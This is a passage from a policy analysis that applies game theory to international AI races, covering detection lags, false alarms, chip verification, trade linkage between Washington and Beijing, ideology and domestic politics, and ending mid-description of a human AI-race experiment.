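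A second version of the model is closer to AI policy. Each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, as a government would if it put *c* above 1.6. Cooperating until the last few rounds is then an equilibrium, but so is racing in every round. If everyone knows that one player would always rather race alone, both race from the start, however unsure that player is about the other.

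Doubt therefore makes a race more likely in Baliga and Sjöström's model and less likely in this one, because the starting points differ. In their model, two governments that would otherwise have trusted each other have to allow for a rival that always races. In this one, both governments were certain to race, and doubt gives each some reason to hope that the other will hold back. If a government declares that it will race whatever its rival does, the rival loses that hope and its own reason to hold back.

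## What if a breach is hard to see?

Abraham and colleagues point out that punishment works only if countries can detect a breach. In their repeated game, each country learns at the end of every round whether its rival has raced, so the model does not allow for slow or mistaken detection. We can add both to the running example. The acceleration gain, *k*, is still 1.6, and *p* is again the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round.

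### A detection lag

Suppose a country can race for *m* rounds before its rival finds out. Both follow the grim trigger, so discovery starts a permanent race, and interim returns are the same whatever the countries do. The earlier calculation still applies, except that the breaker now keeps its advantage if AGI arrives in any of the *m* secret rounds, which has probability 1 − *p*ᵐ. The pact therefore holds if

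*c* > (1 − *p*ᵐ)*k*

With a lag of one round, this condition is the same as the earlier one. If *c* is 1 and *p* is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.98 for a lag of nine rounds and 1.04 for a lag of ten, so the pact holds with a lag of nine rounds but fails with a lag of ten.

The number of rounds matters only because it affects the chance that the race ends before anyone finds the breach. When *c* is 1, that chance must stay below 62.5 per cent. The table shows the longest lag that keeps it low enough at this disaster cost and two others.

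| Chance of AGI per round | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37 rounds | 97 rounds | 275 rounds |
| 5% | 7 | 19 | 54 |
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 26 |
| 20% | 1 | 4 | 12 |

Secret racing may bring AGI closer. If it raises the chance of AGI from 10 to 20 per cent a round, the pact with a *c* of 1 survives a lag of up to four rounds instead of nine.

In a Stag Hunt, where *c* is larger than *k*, no detection lag can destroy the pact, because a government does not benefit from a breach even if nobody ever discovers it. But slow detection increases the loss from trusting a rival that races. If a government thinks its rival is either following the grim trigger or certain to race, the trust threshold becomes (1 − *p*ᵐ)*k*/*c*. With a *c* of 2 and a *p* of 0.9, the threshold rises from 8 per cent for a lag of one round to 33 per cent for five and 52 per cent for ten.

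### Models that stay inside the company

The condition above assumes that a secret head start disappears once the rival starts racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, two firms can advance together no faster than safety research. An extension of the model drops the assumption about head starts. In the extension, each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, a fixed time *L* after building it. Profits and risk depend only on deployed models.

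A firm that secretly races for the whole lag, *L*, builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. If *g* is one half, two years of concealment produce a lead equal to one year of top-speed work. The rival can then race too, but only at the same top speed, so it never closes the gap. A longer lag therefore makes a breach more attractive because it delays the rival's response and increases a lasting lead.

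The effect depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety. The next table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the earlier example of their pacing model.

| Annual risk of disaster beyond the safety threshold | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 1.8% | 1 year |
| 2% | 2.6 years |
| 2.5% | 8 years |
| 3% | 18 years |
| 4% | any lag |

A delay of a few months would matter here only if pacing was barely worthwhile to begin with. But that depends on how fast profits, risk and discounting run. If all three ran ten times as fast, the 2.6 years would shrink to about three months. The extension also leaves out a firm's use of unreleased models to speed up its own research, which could widen its hidden lead.

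If the firms start level, racing by both is an equilibrium at every lag, because a firm that slows down alone does not slow the frontier. This is consistent with the earlier result that racing disappears at high risk, because that result used a stricter test that also covers situations where one firm is already ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by hosting an "embedded evaluator" such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models. If rivals learned of a model when a firm built it, they would respond quickly to a breach.

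Delays in information can hide a rival's restraint as well as its cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, a firm that stops can never restart. In one version, each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, even where it could not be one if firms learned immediately.

Faster news does not always help. In one of their examples, development is extremely dangerous and each firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational rather than a type that never stops. If time is measured in years and news takes more than 2.3 years on average to arrive, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once. Between 2.3 years and about seven months, that equilibrium disappears, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Below seven months, a firm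 does better by stopping first and letting the news reach its rival.

### False alarms

Detection can also produce false alarms. Suppose AGI arrives with probability 0.1 in each round and, if it doesn't, a false alarm sets off the grim trigger with probability 0.05. The chance that either event ends the pact in a given round is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. AGI comes first in 0.1/0.145 of cases, so the pact lasts until AGI about 69 per cent of the time. In the other 31 per cent, both countries end up in a dangerous race although neither has cheated.

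If AGI is further off, inspectors have more time to find a real breach, but there is also more time for a false alarm to end the pact. With a 2 per cent chance of AGI per round and the same rate of false alarms, the pact lasts until AGI only 29 per cent of the time.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because there is less to gain from keeping a promise if the pact may collapse anyway. With a *c* of 1 and the original 10 per cent chance of AGI, the longest lag the pact can survive falls from nine rounds to six.

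### Penalties that end

Temporary penalties can replace the grim trigger when detection is perfect, and when it isn't, they also limit the damage from false alarms. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) gives the classic model of such a strategy. Firms in a cartel agree to limit output and keep prices high. They can't see how much the others produce, only the market price, which falls if a firm cheats but also if demand is weak. The firms therefore choose a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed period and then go back to limiting output.

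In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows that a low price comes from weak demand. They still have to respond with a price war, because cheating would be profitable if they ignored low prices. The price wars sustain the cartel, although an observer might take them as evidence that it had failed.

The same approach works in the running example, but its drawbacks depend heavily on the detection lag. The table shows the shortest penalty that deters a breach, and the chance that AGI arrives during a race that a false alarm started. It keeps *c* at 1, the chance of AGI at 10 per cent a round and the rate of false alarms at 5 per cent.

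| Detection lag | Shortest penalty that deters | Chance that AGI arrives during an accidental race |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1 round of racing | 4% |
| 3 rounds | 4 | 13% |
| 5 rounds | 10 | 23% |
| 6 rounds | 23 | 29% |
| 7 rounds or more | no penalty is enough | – |

When breaches are detected promptly, forgiveness cuts the danger from 31 per cent to 4 per cent. If detection lags by six rounds, the penalty has to be so long that it is hardly better than a permanent race. Governments that want a forgiving treaty therefore need fast detection even more than those that rely on the grim trigger.

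Green and Porter's model also suggests that firms may do better by limiting output less than a monopolist would, because they are then less tempted to cheat and need fewer and shorter price wars to deter it. Similarly, a treaty that allowed moderately fast AI development might last longer than one that demanded a near-halt.

### Three suspects

A government that has kept its promise in a two-member pact knows that any real breach must be its rival's, but with three members it may know that someone has raced without knowing who.

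Adding a third member only slightly shortens the longest lag that the pact survives. In the three-player version of the running example, *k* is 1.64 instead of 1.6, and that lag falls from nine rounds to eight. False alarms matter more, because there is one more country to accuse. If the chance of a false alarm rises in proportion to the number of members, from 5 to 7.5 per cent a round, the chance that the pact lasts until AGI falls from 69 to 60 per cent.

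The penalty is a bigger problem because it also hurts members who kept their word. Green and Porter assume that firms cannot single out a suspected cheater, so a price war hurts every firm. Racing as a penalty in an AI agreement has the same defect. If one of the three members races, the other two respond by racing, which also sets them against each other.

If the other countries knew who had broken the agreement, they could penalize that country alone, for example by cutting its chip supplies. When *c* is 1, a country gains 0.64 by racing while its two rivals show restraint. A penalty of just over 0.64 would remove the temptation if it always fell on the right country. If inspectors could only guess among the three, a guilty country would be punished only a third of the time. The penalty would then have to be about 1.92, and two thirds of the penalties would fall on innocent countries.

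Ownership records would help with some of these cases. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's data, which trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the rest, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Even a known owner may rent out its chips, so inspectors who found a secret cluster in a third country might still not know which government was behind it.

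### Inspection can reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states often refuse closer inspection, even though it could reveal a breach sooner. In the paper's model, state B may secretly arm and state A tries to find out. B can stay closed, which leaves A to rely on its own intelligence, or open up to inspection. Inspection makes A more likely to detect arming, but it may also show A where B is weak and so improve A's prospects in a war or an arms race.

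A deal with inspections has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency.** A must be likely enough to catch B that cheating does not pay.
- **Security.** A must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

The transparency requirement sets a minimum level of inspection, and the security requirement sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible. If inspection revealed only whether each side was complying, a deal would always be possible, no matter how tempting it was to cheat.

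In the running example, with *p* at 0.9, inspectors need at least a 7 per cent chance of catching a secret race in each round if *c* is 1, and at least 24 per cent if *c* is 0.5. The maximum depends on what else they would see while looking.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three historical cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it thought the United States would use the findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, but the great powers still limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, the SALT I agreement of 1972 covered missiles that each superpower could monitor from outside, and the INF Treaty of 1987 included inspections once both sides thought they posed only a mild security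 risk.

The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring can miss a breach but never raises a false alarm, so their minimum level of inspection may be too low for a pact that has to survive false alarms.

AI probably faces a severe version of this trade-off. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be worst for capabilities that are small, quick to deploy or hard to tell from civilian activity, and they consider warships easier to limit than cyber weapons. Large data centres are as easy to count as warships, but monitoring what runs inside them is more like monitoring cyber weapons. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites that hold few military secrets. It should help that private companies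 run the leading American data centres, but those buildings contain model weights and training code, and an inspector who copied them would gain much of what the rivals are competing for.

### What inspectors can check now

Technology could ease the trade-off by confirming that a data centre is following the rules without revealing its models or code. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check projects that use thousands of AI chips for months:

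- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Governments could use the last three with relatively little preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work against a state determined to cheat. The first three could offer stronger and more confidential evidence, but a cheater could probably get around them until engineers substantially improve the devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence of what a known cluster is doing but does not address undeclared clusters.

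Scher and Thiergart (2024) emphasise in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often replace the devices until they are ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, although inspectors cannot watch a site continuously. More access makes a breach easier to find, but it also exposes more secrets. The methods available now are therefore the most likely to exceed Coe and Vaynman's maximum.

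Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for verifying an AI agreement and divided the work into three tasks:

- **Controlling known data centres.** They expect a combination of inspectors, cameras and measurements to be enough, because inspectors could shut down a site if doubts remained.
- **Tracking new chips.** They consider this feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.
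- **Finding hidden chips.** This gets much harder as sites get smaller.

They measure size in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The table gives their assessment of sites that nobody has tried to conceal.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Outward signs | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for so small a building | Mostly |
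| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Rarely |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | No |

The 10 MW boundary comes from a single open study, in which a classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all those below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government hiding a site could also do more to disguise it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

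A rough calculation shows how quickly a hidden site could exceed a limit on training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. Four of the eight proposals prohibit training above a set limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A site with 10,000 chips would pass the lowest limit in about three days but would need eight years to reach the highest. With 100,000 chips, it would reach the highest in under ten months. Inspectors may therefore have only days to stop a violation if the limit is strict, but years if it is loose. These times are not estimates of how long a lag a pact could survive, because exceeding a limit is not the same as building AGI.

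These times will shrink as better algorithms get more out of each chip. An agreement could also restrict research on algorithms, but research is harder to observe than a data centre. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, from whistleblowers and search warrants to reviews of training code. Scher acknowledges that some are not ready to use and others may be undesirable.

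Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what should happen after an inspector finds a violation. They also set aside legal and commercial obstacles, which could block inspections that are technically possible.

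## What changes when AI is bargained over together with trade and ideology?

In the pacts described so far, if one country breaks its word, the other responds by racing more, which harms both. But rivals in AI also trade with each other, and each controls goods the other needs. *Issue linkage* means making behaviour on one subject depend on behaviour on another, for example by ending a tariff deal if the other side breaks an AI pact.

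### How one deal can support another

Suppose two countries have an AI deal and a trade deal, and each deal ends permanently if either country cheats on it. The numbers below show what a country gains immediately by cheating and what it loses later.

| | Gain from cheating | Later loss | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI deal alone | 4 | 3 | No |
| Trade deal alone | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Both, joined | 5 | 7 | Yes |

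If a breach of either deal ends both, a country that cheats on one may as well cheat on the other too. Cheating on both would gain it 5 and lose it 7, so both deals hold. On the trade deal alone, the loss from cheating exceeds the gain by 3. This *slack* is enough to cover the AI deal, where the gain from cheating exceeds the loss by 1.

The idea comes from the economics of cartels. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) studies firms that compete in several markets and identifies conditions under which this contact helps them collude. A firm that could profitably undercut its rivals in one market may hold back because it would lose more in another.

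Linkage only moves slack, the amount by which the loss from cheating exceeds the gain, from one deal to another. If a country that cheated on trade also gained 4 and lost 4, the trade deal would have no slack to move. A country that cheated on both deals would then gain 8 and lose 7, so linking them would not save the AI deal and would bring down the trade deal as well.

There is an exception when the two losses make each other worse. *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* (Spagnolo, 1999) considers firms for which each extra unit of profit matters less than the one before. Two simultaneous losses hurt such a firm more than the same losses taken separately, so contact across markets always makes collusion easier to sustain. In the last example, linkage would work if the loss from both deals ending at once were 9 instead of 7. A mineral shortage and an AI race in the same year might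 well make each other worse for a government in this way.

### A penalty that may come too late

AI has a feature that cartels lack, which is that a cheater might win outright before anyone can punish it. In the running example with a disaster cost, *c*, of 1, an acceleration gain, *k*, of 1.6 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, a pact survives a detection lag of up to nine rounds. Suppose a country caught racing also loses a trade deal, at an extra cost of *S*, but no longer cares about the deal if it reaches AGI first. With a lag of *m* rounds, and with *p* as the chance that AGI does not arrive in a round, the pact holds if

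*c* + *p*ᵐ*S* > (1 − *p*ᵐ)*k*

| Detection lag | Chance that discovery comes before AGI | Trade penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 rounds | 39% | none |
| 10 rounds | 35% | 0.12 |
| 15 rounds | 21% | 1.3 |
| 20 rounds | 12% | 3.3 |

A small trade penalty is enough when inspectors only just miss their deadline. At a lag of 20 rounds, the penalty must equal about two fifths of the difference of 8 between first and second place. If the winner would still need the other country's goods after AGI, a penalty of just over 0.6 would be enough however long the lag. Linking trade to AI is therefore a poor substitute for inspection if governments expect AGI to end the winner's dependence on other countries.

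### What linkage costs

When an AI deal is linked to trade, a trade dispute can end it. In the previous section's example, false alarms occurred in 5 per cent of rounds, and a pact enforced by the grim trigger lasted until AGI 69 per cent of the time. If an unrelated trade dispute also ended the linked deals in 10 per cent of rounds, the pact would last until AGI only 43 per cent of the time.

Linkage can also endanger the trade deal. Suppose an election makes new tariffs more popular, so that the gain from cheating on trade rises from 1 to 3.5. The trade deal would still survive alone, because the loss from cheating is 4. It fails when joined to the AI deal, because the gain from cheating on both is now 7.5 and the loss is 7.

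Letting an AI breach end the trade deal, but not letting a trade breach end the AI deal, is safer only if the AI deal can survive without the trade deal. In the example it can't. Once a quarrel has ended the trade deal, cheating on AI would again gain 4 and lose only 3, so the AI deal would collapse too.

Governments also have to agree on the package in the first place. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, showed that adding issues can create or widen the range of terms that both sides would accept, but can also shrink or eliminate it. Two illustrations:

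- An AI pact is worth 3 to the United States and −1 to China, so China refuses. Tariff cuts worth 3 to China cost the United States 1. The package is worth 2 to each, and both accept.
- An AI pact is worth 2 to each. China adds a demand to end American arms sales to Taiwan, worth 3 to China and −8 to the United States. The package is worth 5 to China and −6 to the United States, and no side payment can rescue it because the total is negative.

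The second case is plausible. President Trump has said that arms sales to Taiwan can be "a very good negotiating chip" with China (Heritage Foundation, 2026), although other officials have said that American policy on Taiwan has not changed.

### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

A leader could also offer the laggard a concession on AI itself. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous technology.

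Two states accumulate knowledge of ordinary AI. In each period a state can fund research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both. Any new discovery at the frontier might be transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the winner and hurts the loser in every later period. Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both race.

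The leader is then certain to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting. Whether both prefer this to a race depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth:

- **Worth little.** A large enough gap prevents a race. The laggard accepts the pact or drops out without one.
- **Worth a moderate amount.** The pact may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A close laggard would rather try to win, and a leader that is far ahead would rather stop sharing.
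- **Worth a lot.** No gap prevents a race.

In one example, the pact works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. An unshared discovery is worth 0.9 a period to its owner, and a shared one 0.45 to each state. The payoff is 1 a period for winning the race and −4 for losing it.

This middle case requires high stakes. Sharing a discovery lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 a period, while coming first instead of second raises it by 5. Ignoring accidents and delays, sharing is worthwhile if it lowers the leader's risk of losing by at least 9 percentage points. If the loss from coming second were only 1, sharing would have to lower that risk by 22.5 points. Stafford and Trager find that the leader would then refuse to share, whatever the size of the gap. Both sides must also expect the pact to last, which requires frequent discoveries, each with only a small chance of being transformative.

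Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail because the gap grows until the laggard can no longer threaten to race, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that expects this will break the deal earlier, and by backward induction the deal can unravel from the start. *The IAEA Solution* finds that sharing can work where payments fail, because it preserves the laggard's threat. In other cases, only payments work.

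The pact can hold without perfect monitoring by either side. A laggard gains little from secret research if transformative AI is far off or accidents are frequent or severe. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share them on a fixed schedule, although the pact could end by mistake if repeated research failures leave the leader with nothing to share.

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their precedent. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to giving up the option of building them without getting anything in return, and the final text of 1968 guaranteed them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Security guarantees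 also helped keep that number low, and some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek the bomb.

Under the pact, the laggard stops racing to transformative AI but the leader continues. This makes the world safer in this model because each researcher causes separate accidents. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a single racer is enough to bring the full harm of a disaster, so the same pact would not reduce that harm. The laggard also has to accept that it will lose, which is easier if it was likely to lose anyway.

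### What Washington and Beijing have linked

The public record shows close links between tariffs, minerals and export controls. It shows much weaker ones between any of these and AI safety.

China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024 in retaliation for American chip curbs, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China added controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs. The two sides agreed a truce in May, under which the United States suspended a 34 per cent tariff for 90 days but kept 10 per cent in place, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). In August the White House extended the suspension to November 10.

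The next round brought in technology. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China answered in October with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both sides then shelved their measures, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The clearest documented linkage is in the agreement that ended this exchange. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the deal that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in South Korea lists these commitments side by side:

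- China would suspend its October controls on rare earths, license exports of gallium, germanium and other minerals, and end its investigations of American chip companies.
- The United States would suspend the subsidiaries rule for a year and take 10 percentage points off its tariffs on Chinese goods.

AI safety does not appear in that list or in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the leaders' May 2026 summit in Beijing. The fact sheet covers rare earths, aircraft and farm goods, and announces a Board of Trade limited to "non-sensitive goods".

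In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI in one eight-hour session in New York, where the United States proposed that each side notify the other of serious AI incidents, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), also describes the AI discussion as part of the economic and trade consultations. Days later, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the Board of Trade, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither government announced that either agreement depended on the other.

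The dispute over chips returned on November 16, when the United States announced a rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American-owned companies. The rule took effect three days later. According to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*, it also covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected rented overseas capacity to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

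China's Foreign Ministry called the rule a breach of the two sides' "common understandings", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). These statements show that China sees a link between chips and the truce. They do not prove that the United States had promised no new curbs, and the 2025 fact sheet suspends one named rule but contains no general promise.

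The broader bargain is an inference. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* describes a "tacit understanding" in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing. The events of 2025 fit that description, but later events fit it less well. On November 24, eight days after Washington announced the chip rule, China extended its suspension of the minerals ban to January 27, 2027, so if the bargain exists, China did not enforce it immediately.

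China may have been willing to forgive one breach, or may have been saving its response for January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the extension lasts only two months and ends at roughly the same time as the tariff truce, which runs until January 10. A short extension keeps the threat available with little downside.

Each side can also think the other cheated first. Before the chip rule, American officials had complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving more slowly than the deal required. Like a low price in Green and Porter's cartel, a slow shipment is ambiguous, because it could come from deliberate obstruction or ordinary delays.

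The effect on AI talks is harder still to document. The same NDTV Profit article suggests that the chip dispute may affect the first formal AI dialogue. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Yet at their Shenzhen summit on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, according to Bessent. The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, so a breach would be hard to establish, let alone punish through trade.

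So far, the two governments' trade bargaining has covered access to the ingredients of AI, but not restraint in developing it. No deal on record resembles the one in the worked example, where the threat of losing trade benefits deters a country from racing. The closest parallel to Stafford and Trager's pact is Trump's suggestion, reported by CNA, that China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. The leader would be sharing older technology, but Trump attached no reported condition that China restrain its AI development.

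Even if the governments added such a condition, the support from trade might not last. Trump said in November that the United States would have all the rare earths it needs within 10 months. In the worked example, the joined deals hold only while the loss from ending the trade deal is greater than 2. If American mines and suppliers reduced that loss from 4 to 1.5, the United States would gain 5 by cheating on both deals and lose only 4.5.

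### Ideology as a payoff and as a belief

Aldana listed ideology among the factors that the two-actor theory left out. Ideology can change the payoffs in a model, because a government may think a rival's victory would be especially bad given the rival's political system. It can also change beliefs, because the government may think such a rival does not keep promises.

The first effect resembles enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. In the running example, first place is worth 10 and second place 2. If a government fears the rival's system so much that second place is worth −6, the gap between first and second place doubles from 8 to 16, and *k* doubles from 1.6 to 3.2. If *c* is 2, this turns a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. If *c* is 10, the game remains a Stag Hunt, but the trust threshold rises from 16 to 32 per cent.

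The second effect lowers the estimated chance that the rival will hold back. Take the case in which *c* is 10 and a government initially puts that chance at 40 per cent:

| Effect of ideology | Trust threshold | Estimated chance of rival's restraint | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 40% | Hold back |
| On payoffs only | 32% | 40% | Hold back |
| On beliefs only | 16% | 25% | Hold back |
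| On both | 32% | 25% | Race |

It is useful to separate distrust from fear of defeat because they call for different remedies. Inspections can reduce distrust, but they don't make defeat more tolerable. A guarantee that the winner would share its benefits or leave the loser's political system alone might do that, if the loser believed it.

The argument for a democratic lead appeals to both payoffs and distrust. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because national security would be in danger if Chinese projects moved ahead. That danger is a claim about payoffs. Distrust shapes his conditions for a global agreement. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he thinks an agreement would need either strong verification or a scope narrow enough that a breach would not bring an existential military advantage.

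A narrow agreement lowers *k*, the gain from a breach, but it may also prevent less harm. If *c* is 2, reducing *k* from 1.6 to 0.4 would lower the trust threshold from 80 to 20 per cent. If the narrower agreement prevented only a quarter of the original disaster cost, the threshold would return to 80 per cent. Amodei's examples range from bans on particular dangerous uses to limits on how fast AI can improve itself. The best candidates are agreements where cheating gains little but could still cause great harm.

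The main reply is that in a shared disaster it would not matter which political system had won. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people. If he is right, a democracy that built one would be no safer than a dictatorship that did.

The strength of this reply depends on the probabilities. A government might consider a rival's victory exactly as bad as a disaster. In the running example, racing against a restrained rival raises that government's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium if racing adds more than 20 points to the chance of disaster. That threshold would rise to 50 points if speed made as much difference as the model allows. Such a government will race for ideological reasons if it thinks racing adds 5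 points to the chance of disaster, but it will want a pact even with a rival it detests if it thinks racing adds 60.

Even with this reply, the hostile government's choice still depends on whether it believes its rival will hold back. If racing adds 25 percentage points to the chance of disaster, the government needs to be 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If racing adds 50 points, it needs to be 40 per cent sure.

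Trying to keep a lead can also conflict with issue linkage. Amodei favours stopping chip smuggling and remote access to data centres, which is close to the aim of the November rule. China treats that rule as a breach of the leaders' understandings. Restrictions may widen the lead that would allow American companies to slow down, but they endanger the trade benefits that could help enforce a pact.

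### Leaders who also negotiate at home

The models so far treat each country as one decision-maker. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam proposed an alternative, the *two-level game*, in which leaders negotiate with each other while each also needs approval at home from legislators, ministries, companies or voters. Putnam called the set of international deals that could win this approval a country's *win-set*, and a deal is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

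Suppose the two governments are negotiating over how far the United States will relax its chip controls, on a scale from 0 to 10. China will accept nothing below 4 and the president would go up to 7, so the two leaders could settle anywhere between 4 and 7. If Congress will accept no more than 3, no deal is possible. But if China would settle for as little as 2, the same limit helps the president, who can credibly refuse to go above 3.

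The American win-set may be shrinking. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, and Guo told CNA that Trump is now less able to keep promises. William Yang of the International Crisis Group said Democrats were signalling they would press for strict controls on advanced AI chips, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit called such measures a likely red line for Beijing.

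The administration is divided too. Bessent complained publicly that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. Guo said that Chinese officials see this infighting and "don't really know who they can talk to".

Putnam distinguished a leader who chooses to break a deal from one who cannot get it approved or carried out at home. A rival may respond to both in the same way. If *c* is 2, China needs to be 80 per cent sure of American restraint. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that the American president intends to comply, but sees a 20 per cent chance that Congress or a government department will block compliance. Its confidence in American restraint is then 72 per cent, so it races. Warm relations between the two presidents would make China more confident of the American president's intentions, but would not change the chance of compliance being blocked.

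Chinese interests are also divided, although less is publicly known about how they influence Xi. The day after Washington announced the chip rule, shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 per cent at their lowest, while the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent. A deal that reopened access to American chips would help the developers and could hurt domestic chipmakers.

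Adding issues can widen a win-set by giving more people a reason to support the deal. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump asked Xi to buy more from American farmers. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group said such a deal could help Trump politically in agricultural states. If those purchases depended on an AI pact, farm-state politicians would have a reason to defend the pact even if they cared little about AI. But a broader package also gives opponents more to attack. If it limited tariffs on Chinese goods, a legislator who wanted those tariffs would have a reason to vote against the whole package, including the AI pact.

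## What do experiments and war games show?

Payoff tables show what a player should do, but real players may act differently. Researchers have tested this by putting people and language models into simplified AI races, and by having groups of experts play governments and companies in tabletop exercises.

### People racing in pairs

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of strangers played rival technology companies. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies; 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

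In every round, each player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Unsafe choices also raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out everything a player had earned in the race, though only the winner, or players who tied, faced this risk. A player who was unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment, and one who was unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

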